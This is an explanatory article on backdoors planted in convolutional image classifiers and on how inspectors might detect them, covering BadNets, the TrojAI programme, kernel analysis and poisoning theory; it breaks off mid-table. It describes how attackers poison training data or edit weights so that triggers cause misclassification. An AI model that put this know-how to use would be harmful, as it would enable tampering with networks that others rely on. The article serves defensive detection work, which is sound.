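# Backdoors in the kernels of vision networks: why surplus parameters hide them and how to look for them

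## Kernels, backdoors and what an inspector has to work with

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises images by means of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Such networks identify plants and animals, and they help cars read the road. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody puts into a network on purpose and that appears only when an image carries a particular pattern or change, the trigger. Without the trigger the network works about as well as an honest one. ("Trojan" means the same thing and survives in the names of programmes and papers.)

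The danger comes from how people obtain networks. Training takes a lot of data and sometimes weeks of computing, so many users hand the job to a cloud service, buy a finished network from a vendor, or download one and adapt it. They then have to decide whether to trust a file of several million numbers, usually without having seen any of the training.

### From an image patch to one number

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a much smaller grid of learned weights, the kernel, across its input. As Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get the output for that position.

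A 3×3 kernel with −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right responds to vertical edges. Over a patch of even brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with brightness 20 on the left and 200 on the right, the output is (3 × 200) − (3 × 20) = 540. The layer applies the same nine weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of where the vertical edges are.

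Real layers take in several grids at once. Each input grid gets its own kernel, and the layer adds the resulting maps together, cell by cell, into a single output map, which is a channel. (Some papers use "filter" for the whole set of kernels behind one channel.) The layer then adds a constant, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes its channels on as the input grids of the next layer. So the number of kernel weights in a layer is

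output channels × input channels × kernel height × kernel width.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the ResNet, a well-known family of networks. Its first layer has 64 output channels, 3 input channels (the colours) and 7×7 kernels, which gives 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights. The kernels move two pixels at a time across a 224×224-pixel image with a border of three zeros on each side, so they take ⌊(224 + 6 − 7) / 2⌋ + 1 = 112 positions along each side. Each output channel therefore uses 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 weights to produce all 112 × 112 = 12,544 values of its map.

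Layers near the end of the network have 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 kernels. Each of these layers has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 = 2,359,296 weights, in 262,144 kernels. A person could look through the first layer's 192 kernels in a few minutes, but the later layers have too many to inspect by eye.

The 50-layer ResNet has three of these large layers, which together hold about 7.1 million weights, more than five times the 1.28 million images in the training set that He and colleagues used. Such networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have many more adjustable weights than the task needs. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) points out that the word has no agreed formal definition. One common version compares the number of weights with the number of training examples, but redundant examples can inflate the second number without making the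 task any harder. Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, stress the ability to fit even noisy training data perfectly. The definition in *Over-parameterization* (2022) is closest to an inspector's concern, because an attacker can store something else in weights that the task can spare. It calls a network over-parameterised if the network could lose some of its weights and still reach almost zero error on its training data.

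### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a classifier distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and an attacker wants it to classify any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The sticker is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built this network in *BadNets*. The idea of putting backdoors in image classifiers originated with that paper, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors.

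Gu and colleagues formally state the attacker's two aims. The network must reach the accuracy the user demands on the user's own test images, and on images with the trigger it must give a different answer from an honestly trained network. The simplest design would add a second network that detects stickers and overrides the first, but the user normally specifies the architecture and would notice an extra part. The sticker detector therefore has to be in the weights of the network the user ordered. An attacker can put it there through the training data. Majurski, Juba and colleagues, in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, describe a training set with a few additional stop signs that bear yellow squares and are labelled "speed limit sign". An attacker with access to the finished file can also change the weights directly.

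Each aim has its measure. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and T(x) for the same image with the trigger added:

clean accuracy = (clean test images for which f(x) is the true label) ÷ (all clean test images)

attack success rate = (triggered images for which f(T(x)) is the target class) ÷ (all triggered images)

The second count leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since reading a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign is not evidence of a backdoor. If the backdoor is meant to work only on stop signs, the count includes only stop signs.

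Gu and colleagues tried three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, and compared the results with an honest network (all figures in per cent):

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

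They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Overall clean accuracy barely distinguishes the backdoored networks from the network without a backdoor, and the flower network even scores higher. The middle column shows a clearer difference, because the bomb network loses 12 points on speed-limit signs. But that loss is visible only in comparison with the first row of the table, and someone who has received a single network from a stranger has no such baseline. As far as the recipient can tell, speed-limit signs may just be hard to classify.

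Inspectors must also distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are images altered after training to fool a network that has no backdoor. Adversarial examples exploit a weakness that nobody planted, but the two can look identical from the outside, since in both cases a small patch on the image can change the label. Reese and colleagues count this among the persistent sources of confusion in their programme, along with networks that misclassify images because of poor training.

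### What the inspector has, and lacks

Users customarily check a delivered network by running it on images that the supplier has never seen and accepting it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored network passes because the test images do not contain the trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of the same US programme, notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or it would spoil the network's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. A larger set of ordinary test images therefore does not help much.

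The inspector does have the network's architecture and all its weights. The architecture can contain hidden behaviour too, but it is easier to check. Most networks follow published designs, and Reese and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to compare a delivered network with the published definition and ask the supplier to justify any differences. The weights can't be checked this way, because honest training from a different random start produces entirely different numbers.

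An inspector who has only the weights can use weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the stored numbers without running the network. An inspector who can run the network and has a few clean images can attempt trigger inversion, a search for a small image change that makes the network assign many images to one class. Some methods also need reference models, which are networks known to be clean or backdoored, to train or calibrate a detector. These are the hardest to obtain, because a user with the resources to train dozens of clean copies would have little reason to buy the network. Public collections exist for popular architectures, but there may be none for an unusual network.

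The inspector does not have the training data or a trustworthy account of the training. They also do not know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether there is a backdoor at all.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each network a score, with higher scores for more suspicious networks. Researchers mostly compare detectors by their AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of backdoored networks that a detector flags against the share of clean networks that it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network above a randomly chosen clean one.

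Suppose a detector gives three clean networks the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three backdoored networks 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean network, the backdoored one scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guessed at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.0.

Halving all six scores keeps their order, so the AUC is still 0.89, but every network now falls below 0.5, and an inspector who raises the alarm at 0.5 would pass all three backdoored networks. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but not where it is, and an inspector with one network and no reference models has little basis for choosing one. The AUC also doesn't reflect how common backdoors are among the networks that people actually receive.

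### TrojAI as a source of evidence

Much of the best evidence on detectors comes from TrojAI, the programme behind the final report. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The programme initially covered detection, and a 2022 extension added the repair of backdoored networks. The final report is dated 23 January 2026. TrojAI was designed around the inspector's situation, in which a third party supplies a finished network. The test teams produced 19,264 trained networks, about half of them with backdoors. The five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers account for 6,479 of the networks, and other rounds covered object detection, text, game-playing agents and malware.

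In a typical round, the organisers trained a population of clean and backdoored networks and split it into three parts. They published the training part with its labels so that teams could build detectors on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the test part on its own server, where it ran each team's detector without an internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The test networks stayed there because the programme wanted automatic tools, and teams that received the networks could have examined them by hand. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, so they could raise a detector's score by trial and error. The third part, the holdout set, was used to measure how much of a score came from this.

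The first scoring rule was cross entropy, which penalises a detector according to how much probability it gave to the wrong answer. A detector that gives a clean network a 0.9 chance of having a backdoor receives a moderate penalty, and one that gives it 1.0 receives an enormous penalty. Teams spent their time adjusting probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, which scores how well a detector ranks the networks regardless of calibration. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which evaluates a detector on TrojAI networks, reports both figures and calls cross entropy the stricter one.

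The opening round, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, has 1,000 training networks and 100 hidden test networks, all of which sort artificial traffic signs into five classes with more than 99% accuracy. Half of the training networks have a backdoor whose trigger is a polygon of a single colour on the sign. The designers varied the architecture, the size of the polygon and the share of training images that carried it, and found that none of the three made much difference to how well detectors did. Each network came with example images from the five classes. Because of a software bug, four training networks and two test networks labelled as poisoned contained no trigger. Even without these errors, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 when there are about 50 test networks with a backdoor and 50 without, so small gaps between detectors in that round mean little.

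Later rounds used more varied triggers. Some backdoors responded to a colour filter over the whole image, which a search for a compact patch misses. Others worked only on one class of object, in one place on the object or in one colour, and a single network could hold up to four backdoors. The organisers also supplied fewer reference models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored network, because real inspectors have few. By contrast, the 2024 paper on linear weight classification evaluated its method only on rounds with at least 40 training networks per architecture.

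TrojAI scores may overstate how well a detector would work on a network from an unknown supplier. The organisers left out networks that fell short of their accuracy requirements and tried to make the rest resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would not mistake ordinary faults for backdoors. A supplier's network has not been through this process. Where the organisers could, they also trained each network from its own random start, which scatters the weights and makes them harder to analyse. Where they adapted many networks from one public network, as in the object-detection rounds, the weights stayed close to the original, and a detector could look for those that had changed. An inspector can do the same after finding out which public network a supplier started from and obtaining a clean copy.

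## How much a person can read in a trained kernel

An inspector who opens a weights file will probably start with the first layer. Its kernels work directly on the image's red, green and blue channels, so each set of three can be viewed as a small colour picture. In a network trained on photographs, many of these pictures show stripes at various angles, soft edges or spots of colour. Image-processing engineers used filters of these shapes long before networks learned them, and most of the shapes have a formula.

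### Gabor kernels in the first layer

The striped kernels resemble Gabor functions. A Gabor function is a wave that fades with distance from its centre, and Cui, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Analytic Convolutional Layer*, write it as

G(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²)) × cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Here x and y give a cell's position relative to the centre of the kernel. The five parameters have simple meanings:

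- θ, the orientation, turns the stripes.
- λ, the wavelength, is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- ψ, the phase, slides the stripes sideways, so that the centre of the kernel falls on a bright stripe, a dark one or the boundary between them.
- σ sets how far the pattern reaches before it fades.
- γ, the aspect ratio, sets the length of the stripes. At 1 the pattern fades equally in all directions, and below 1 the stripes get longer.

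A 7×7 kernel with θ = 0, λ = 4, σ = 2, γ = 1 and ψ = 0 has the middle row 0, −0.61, 0, 1, 0, −0.61, 0, and it responds to a thin bright vertical line on a dark background. If ψ is 90 degrees instead, the row becomes −0.32, 0, 0.88, 0, −0.88, 0, 0.32, and the kernel responds to a vertical edge with the bright side on the left. Someone who knows the five parameters can tell what the kernel does without looking at its 49 weights.

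Cui and colleagues fixed γ at 1, which leaves four parameters per kernel, and fitted the Gabor function to one pattern from the first layer of a 50-layer ResNet. The pattern consists of three 7×7 kernels, one for each colour, with 147 weights in total, and three Gabor functions reproduce it with 12 parameters. Cui and colleagues picked this pattern for the demonstration. They also used several other functions, such as the Laplacian of Gaussian, which is a round spot inside a ring of the opposite sign and has one parameter, its width. They accept that some learned kernels match none of the functions they know.

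They also measured what a network loses when its first layer has to use such shapes. They took a 34-layer ResNet pretrained on photographs, replaced its first layer, which has 192 kernels, and trained the network on Oxford 102 Flowers, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower.

| Kernels in the first layer | Adjustable parameters in that layer | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All learned freely | 9,408 | 91.79 |
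| Half learned freely, half from formulas | 4,962 (47% fewer) | 90.68 |
| All from formulas | 498 (95% fewer) | 86.10 |
| All plain averages | 0 | 73.39 |

Formulas for half of the kernels cost about one percentage point, and formulas for all of them cost nearly six, so the freely learned kernels hold something useful that the formulas miss. (Each figure is the best test accuracy that the network reached at any time in training, which flatters all four rows a little.)

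The bottom row matters most to an inspector. With a first layer that only averages neighbouring pixels, the network still classified 73% of the flowers correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. The network evidently distinguishes the flowers mostly in its later layers, which have far more weights. One late layer of a ResNet is about 250 times the size of the whole first layer.

An inspector who recognises every first-layer kernel has cleared only that layer. A backdoor doesn't need an odd-looking kernel there. If the trigger is a yellow sticker, for example, the edge and colour kernels of a clean network already respond to its straight edges and strong colour. The backdoor lies in how later layers use those responses.

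### Empty kernels and repeated shapes

In the later layers, most kernels are 3×3 and take their inputs from the previous layer's channels. A picture of such a kernel shows nine weights, but the inspector doesn't know what the channel they apply to represents. It is hard to say anything about one of these kernels alone, but a program can measure properties of a whole layer.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, did this on a large scale. They gathered 647 trained networks, most of them public, and extracted every ordinary 3×3 kernel, more than 1.4 billion in 21,436 layers. For each layer they computed two numbers. Sparsity is the share of near-empty kernels:

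S = (kernels whose nine weights are all close to zero) ÷ (all kernels in the layer)

Entropy measures how varied the shapes are. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds nine basic shapes whose mixtures reproduce all the kernels in the layer, and works out what share of the variation each basic shape accounts for. With a₁ to a₉ for these shares, the entropy is

H = −(a₁ log₁₀ a₁ + a₂ log₁₀ a₂ + … + a₉ log₁₀ a₉).

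If one shape accounts for everything, H is 0, and the layer consists of copies of that shape at different strengths. If two shapes account for 90% and 10%, H is about 0.14. If all nine contribute equally, H is at its maximum of about 0.95. A large layer of random numbers gives roughly the same value. H averaged 0.69 across the collection, falling from about 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones.

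To study the effect of surplus weights, Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard architectures on small, easy image sets such as CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The smallest versions were almost as accurate as the largest, so the researchers treated the larger ones as over-parameterised. They compared these with networks trained on ImageNet, the usual training set for ResNets, which is much harder and has photographs in 1,000 classes. The over-parameterised networks had more near-empty kernels, increasingly so with depth. In some late layers the entropy was close to zero, meaning that the kernels were little more than scaled copies of the same few shapes. The effect was weaker in networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes.

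Layers of blank and duplicated kernels are common in ordinary networks, so finding one is not enough to suggest tampering. In about one layer in ten of the collection, more than half of the kernels were near-empty. Networks for medical images had extreme numbers of them. Too little training data or too short a training run can have the same effect. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had almost no empty kernels in their deeper layers. Both measures therefore shift with ordinary decisions about training, and Gavrikov and Keuper could not find a general threshold for either "too sparse" or "too uniform". They recommend judging case by case. Their study shows that large networks often have spare capacity, but it did not look for backdoors, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor would change either measure.

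More encouragingly, when they trained the same small ResNet several times from different random starts, they got almost the same mix of kernel shapes each time. Statistical tests on the weights can use this regularity, but it doesn't help a person looking at pictures of the kernels.

### Depthwise kernels: readable at every depth

In networks built from depthwise-separable layers, the kernels stay recognisable even in the deepest layers. An ordinary layer has a kernel for every pair of an input and an output channel. A depthwise-separable layer applies a single kernel to each input channel, then computes every output channel as a weighted sum of the filtered channels. This second step, called pointwise, uses one number per pair of channels and has no spatial pattern. With k×k kernels and C channels on each side, the ordinary layer needs k²C² weights and the depthwise-separable one needs k²C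 + C², as Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) explain in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*. For 3×3 kernels and 512 channels, the depthwise-separable layer has 4,608 + 262,144 = 266,752 weights, about a ninth as many as the ordinary one.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, sampled kernels at random from both kinds of network. Those from ordinary networks, including ResNets, looked shapeless, but the depthwise kernels had clear patterns, even in the deepest layers. To sort the depthwise kernels, the researchers trained a small network to compress each one into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild it from that number. Kernels with similar shapes got similar numbers, and the researchers labelled ranges of these numbers by eye.

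Most of the labels describe variations on one shape, the difference of Gaussians. A Gaussian is a smooth round bump, and subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one leaves a positive centre with a negative ring. The kernels had this shape, its negative, or its first or second derivative, and some formed a cross. The derivatives respond to edges and bars.

The method matched 97% of the depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern convolutional network, to a rebuilt shape. It matched 81% in the small version of HorNet, another design, and only 57% in ConvMixer, which has noisier weights. The criterion was fairly loose, since a kernel counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a rebuilt shape was above about 0.7, where 1 means an identical shape.

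In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) reduced the variety much further, to eight shapes. They started with 50 candidates and repeatedly discarded the one whose removal did the least harm. They then replaced each of the 6,624 depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with a scaled copy of the closest of the eight plus a constant. Without any retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. With eight random shapes it fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. When they trained the network from scratch with the eight shapes frozen, it reached 82.7%, against 82.5% with ordinary training.

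Lindeberg and colleagues found formulas for the eight. Four take the difference between neighbouring pixels, one in each direction. Two are smoother detectors of horizontal and vertical edges. Of the other two, one blurs and one sharpens. Apart from its type, each has only one or two parameters, which set its width. A network with these idealised kernels was almost as accurate as one with learned kernels.

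An inspector could compare each depthwise kernel with a short list of formulas and pick out the exceptions, but this would cover only a tiny part of the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has about 28 million weights, and its 6,624 kernels of 7×7 account for 324,576 of them, or 1.2%. Nearly all the rest are in the pointwise steps, where each kernel is a single number and has no shape to recognise.

Another experiment suggests that this unreadable part also holds most of a network's class-specific information. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural things. They trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made half, froze its depthwise kernels and trained all the other weights from scratch on the natural half. The network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network trained entirely on natural things. Shuffling the frozen kernels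 among the layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

By contrast, a 50-layer ResNet kept 92.5% of its accuracy when its convolutional layers were frozen and moved to the other half. The comparison is uneven because an ordinary layer filters and mixes channels with the same weights, so freezing it also freezes the mixing, whereas the ConvNeXt could relearn its mixing. Still, if kernels learned from man-made objects work equally well for plants and animals, they can contain very little information about any particular class. A backdoor connects a trigger to a class, and the mixing weights are the natural place for that connection.

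### Can people find a planted trigger with pictures?

An inspector can also study which images make a channel respond, without reading its weights. Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features*, altered photographs so that one chosen channel kept its response while every other channel in the layer responded as little as possible. This worked well in the last two blocks of VGG-16, an older network, where the leftover response of the other channels was 0.07 on their scale, compared with 0.55 in the second block and 0.34 in the third. Channels in the middle of the network overlap so much that it is hard to find an image that shows what one of them does alone.

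In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether pictures of this kind help people find backdoors. They put 12 backdoors into a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley or a strawberry. Four were triggered by a style that covered the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans or elephant skin. The other four were triggered by a real object already in the photograph, so that the network labeled a picture with a fork in it a "cicada". Attack success rates were 82% to 100% for the patches and styles, and 31% to 43% for the real objects.

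Nine visualisation tools then produced ten images each for every backdoor. Some tools searched for a patch that made the network assign other photographs to the target class, and others built an image that strongly activated a chosen neuron. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

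With the best single tool, people averaged 49%. The group that saw all the images did best, but the difference was not statistically significant. None of the tools succeeded with the style triggers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did worse than the human participants on the same questions.

Casper and colleagues compared visualising the output neuron for the target class with visualising the ten neurons in the previous layer that raised that output most. Visualising the inner neurons helped people less. They think this is probably because a network recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and because most inner neurons show features unrelated to the trigger. This is discouraging for attempts to find a backdoor by examining channels one at a time, but searching for directions that combine many channels might still work.

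They also tried 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Even on images that contained a patch trigger, most of the tools struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. An inspector would not have such images.

The survey was easier than real inspection in several ways. The researchers pointed the tools at the right target class, whereas someone inspecting an ImageNet network would have to consider 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images at ten per class. The participants knew that one of the eight options was correct. All the triggers were things that people can recognise and name, because the aim was to evaluate tools for human use. However, the participants were members of the public, and a specialist with time to experiment might have done better.

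A competition the following year gave specialists that chance. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, invited entrants to beat the 49% record, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so with an image generator that it had tuned to produce misleading patches. The organisers also asked entrants to identify four further triggers in the same network by any means they liked. The entrants knew that each trigger was a real object but not which one. Five entries sent in guesses:

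| Secret trigger | Target class | Attack success rate (%) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6 | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0 | 3 of 5 |

Fifteen correct answers out of 20, with no list of options, is much better than the survey results might suggest, especially for triggers that worked less than half the time. One entry's wrong answers included "boxing gloves" for the punching bag and "barrel" for the drum. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, so a network without a backdoor would probably make the same associations. Tools that search for whatever activates a class will find these ordinary features along with the trigger, and someone has to tell them apart.

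The two entries that found all four triggers both compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method ranked words by how strongly the network's output for a class responded to the concept each word named, minus the same measurement for a clean ImageNet network. Yun's team looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. Clean copies of standard ImageNet architectures are free to download, but there may be nothing comparable for a network trained on a supplier's private data.

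All five entries ran the network rather than inspecting its kernels, and most searched for images that produced the target class. The organisers conclude from the survey and the competition that people with the right tool could find every patch and every natural object, but not the style triggers. Those triggers resemble the colour filters that the TrojAI organisers used in their later rounds, so this gap is a concern for inspectors.

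### Would fixed kernels make a network safer?

A designer could avoid hard-to-read learned kernels by building the network from kernels that people already understand. The frozen eight-shape networks are one example. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, built another from the 18-layer ResNet. They replaced every spatial kernel with one of 16 fixed 3×3 edge detectors and trained only the final layer and the weights that combine the filtered channels. This reduced the number of adjustable parameters from 11.23 million to 1.46 million.

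Both networks were trained from scratch on six image sets. The fixed-kernel network was more accurate on three, by 8.4 percentage points on a set of everyday objects, 7.3 on flowers and 2.2 on aircraft. It was less accurate on birds (by 5.5 points), CIFAR-10 (2.2) and cars (0.8). For some tasks, then, a buyer could ask for fixed kernels without giving up accuracy.

No one knows whether it would make a backdoor harder to plant or easier to find. Cui and colleagues, Linse and colleagues and the studies of the eight shapes all measured accuracy, and none reports a test with a backdoor. Cui and colleagues say their layers make a network more reliable, but their experiments don't address tampering.

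There is one clear advantage. An inspector can check fixed kernels against the published list, number by number, just like an architecture.

The supplier still learns the combining weights from data, and these weights are enough to build complicated detectors. Weighted sums of a horizontal and a vertical edge kernel respond to edges at any angle, and later layers can combine edges into corners and outlines. Linse and colleagues generated images that strongly activated their network's class outputs, and these included a recognisable face, with nose, hair and chin, and a motorbike with two wheels and a saddle. A network that can build a face detector from 16 edge kernels can presumably also build a detector for a square sticker.

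The exact choice of kernels may not restrict a network much either. Linse and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Gavrikov and Keuper in which networks classified images successfully by learning combinations of fixed random kernels, particularly when they had many channels. Edge kernels did better than random ones in Linse and colleagues' own tests, but if random kernels also work, a reader can learn little about what the finished network computes from a list of familiar shapes. Any protection would have to come mainly from having fewer free weights, and none of these experiments shows how few would stop an attacker.

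## Why surplus parameters help an attacker

Researchers often blame spare weights for making backdoors easy to plant and hard to detect. As Reese and colleagues explain, an over-parameterised network has "wiggle room" for a backdoor, so it can hold one without getting worse at its main task. The backdoor changes many weights a little, and the changes blend in with the random variation among redundant weights. They should stand out more in a network that needs most of its capacity for the main task.

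This reasoning combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, about planting backdoors, is that the main task leaves weights free and that these can hold a second rule without lowering clean accuracy. The second, about finding backdoors, is that this rule changes each weight only slightly and that an inspector cannot tell such changes from the ordinary differences between trained networks.

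### How much the main task leaves free

The most direct way to find out whether a network has surplus weights is to prune it, which means removing the weights closest to zero, and check whether it still works. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned networks with backdoors in *Quarantine*. They poisoned 1% of a training set, trained a network on it and removed the smallest 20% of the weights. Then they reset the other weights to their starting values, trained again on the same data and repeated the cycle. Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so about 11% are left after ten rounds. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and attack success rate both held up until about 90% of the weights were gone, so about a tenth of the weights was enough for both the main task and the backdoor.

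The NIST team in TrojAI estimated spare capacity differently, by counting on-off patterns. At each position in a layer's output, a channel is either above zero or not, so 64 channels have 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. The team ran 2,500 training images of one type of traffic sign through a 101-layer ResNet and recorded the patterns in an early layer with 64 channels and 56×56 positions. Each image produces one pattern per position, so the most they could have recorded was 2,500 × 56 × 56 = 7.84 million different patterns. Reese and colleagues report 5.37 million. Even if each class used 7.84 million patterns, the layer would have enough for 2.35 trillion classes. That figure greatly exaggerates the usable capacity, because any given set of weights can produce only some of the patterns. Gavrikov and Keuper found near-duplicate kernels in over-parameterised networks, which also suggests spare capacity.

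Spare weights are useful to an attacker only if they can change the network's output on images with the trigger without changing it on any others. This depends on the data as well as the network.

### Memorisation capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define a number that measures the room for a second rule. They consider a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a family of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers, from which training picks one. The family includes a classifier h* that is always right.

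Now take k separate groups of inputs that do not occur in ordinary data. The family can memorise these groups on top of h* if, for every possible way of labelling the k groups, it contains a classifier that

- gives every input in each group that group's label, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary data with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such groups exist. For backdoors, an attacker must be able to create the groups by adding a trigger to the images outside the target class. The trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign, must not change the image's true label.

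Manoj and Blum's main result is that a data-poisoning backdoor attack can meet their definition of success exactly when this capacity is at least 1. In that case, the attacker can succeed by adding enough triggered, mislabelled examples to the training data. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once.

A classifier for two-pixel images illustrates this. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the pixels, measured from mid-grey. In ordinary images x₂ is always 0, while x₁ lies between 1 and 2 for class +1 and between −2 and −1 for class −1. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and uses the sign of the result as the label. If w₁ = 1, it classifies every ordinary image correctly whatever w₂ is, because x₂ = 0.

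Suppose the trigger sets x₂ to 5 and the target class is −1. A triggered image with x₁ = 1.5 scores 1.5 if w₂ = 0, and the classifier correctly labels it +1. If w₂ = −1, the score is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 and the label is −1. The label changes in the same way for every x₁ between 1 and 2. The family therefore contains two classifiers that are both perfect on ordinary images, so no test on those images can distinguish them. They disagree on the whole triggered group, so the capacity is at least 1.

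More generally, if the inputs have d dimensions and the ordinary data occupy only s of them, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. With enough surplus, the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that, for such a classifier, a random direction will probably work as a trigger once d exceeds a constant times s log(s/δ)/γ², where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and γ is the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the boundary between the classes.

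The number of poisoned examples that guarantees a successful attack depends on the model family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. More flexible families have a higher VC dimension, so the guarantee requires more poisoned examples for them, although a real attack may need far fewer. The number needed for the guarantee does not depend on how much clean data the user has, so the poisoned share of the training set can become tiny as the user collects more data.

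Memorisation capacity depends on how much flexibility a model has beyond what the data and the task require, not just on how many weights it has. If ordinary data fill a convex region that spans all dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of 0 even with a billion weights, because any shift in its boundary misclassifies some ordinary inputs. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the correct rule switches label s times, and the learner may use up to d switches. Although the data fill the whole range, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Changing the label at a single isolated point takes two switches, so a learner that needs one switch and has five available has room for two extra rules.

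A user who controls the training can also leave less room for a backdoor without removing any weights. In the two-pixel example, suppose the user requires every training image to score at least 1 on the correct side of zero and limits the length of the weight vector to 1. With ordinary images, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 meet both conditions. But if a poisoned image has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the label −1, then w₂ must be −2 or lower, and the vector's length is at least √5 ≈ 2.2, which is over the limit. Training then can't fit all the data, which warns the user that some of it may be poisoned, but someone who receives a finished network doesn't get this warning. Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result for triggers no larger than γ.

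These results are hard to apply directly to a ResNet. They cover two classes and a learner that fits its training data perfectly, and Manoj and Blum calculate capacities only for simple families. The impossibility result also assumes an attacker who accepts no loss of clean accuracy, but Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks lost up to three percentage points and the attacks still worked.

### How strong a trigger has to be

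To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a poison fraction, π, and a trigger strength, α. A small π is harder to notice in the training data, and a small α is harder to notice in an image. A backdoor may be possible but require a π or α too large to be practical. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (2026), Seddik and Seddik calculate how much α has to grow when π shrinks, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

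The ordinary data form two clouds of points with the same bell-shaped spread, centred on μ for class +1 and on −μ for class −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of class +1, moves these points a distance α in the trigger direction v and relabels them −1. The training data now consist of three clouds:

| Cloud | Share of training data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, source class | (1 − π)/2 | μ | +1 |
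| Clean, target class | 1/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Poisoned | π/2 | μ + αv | −1 |

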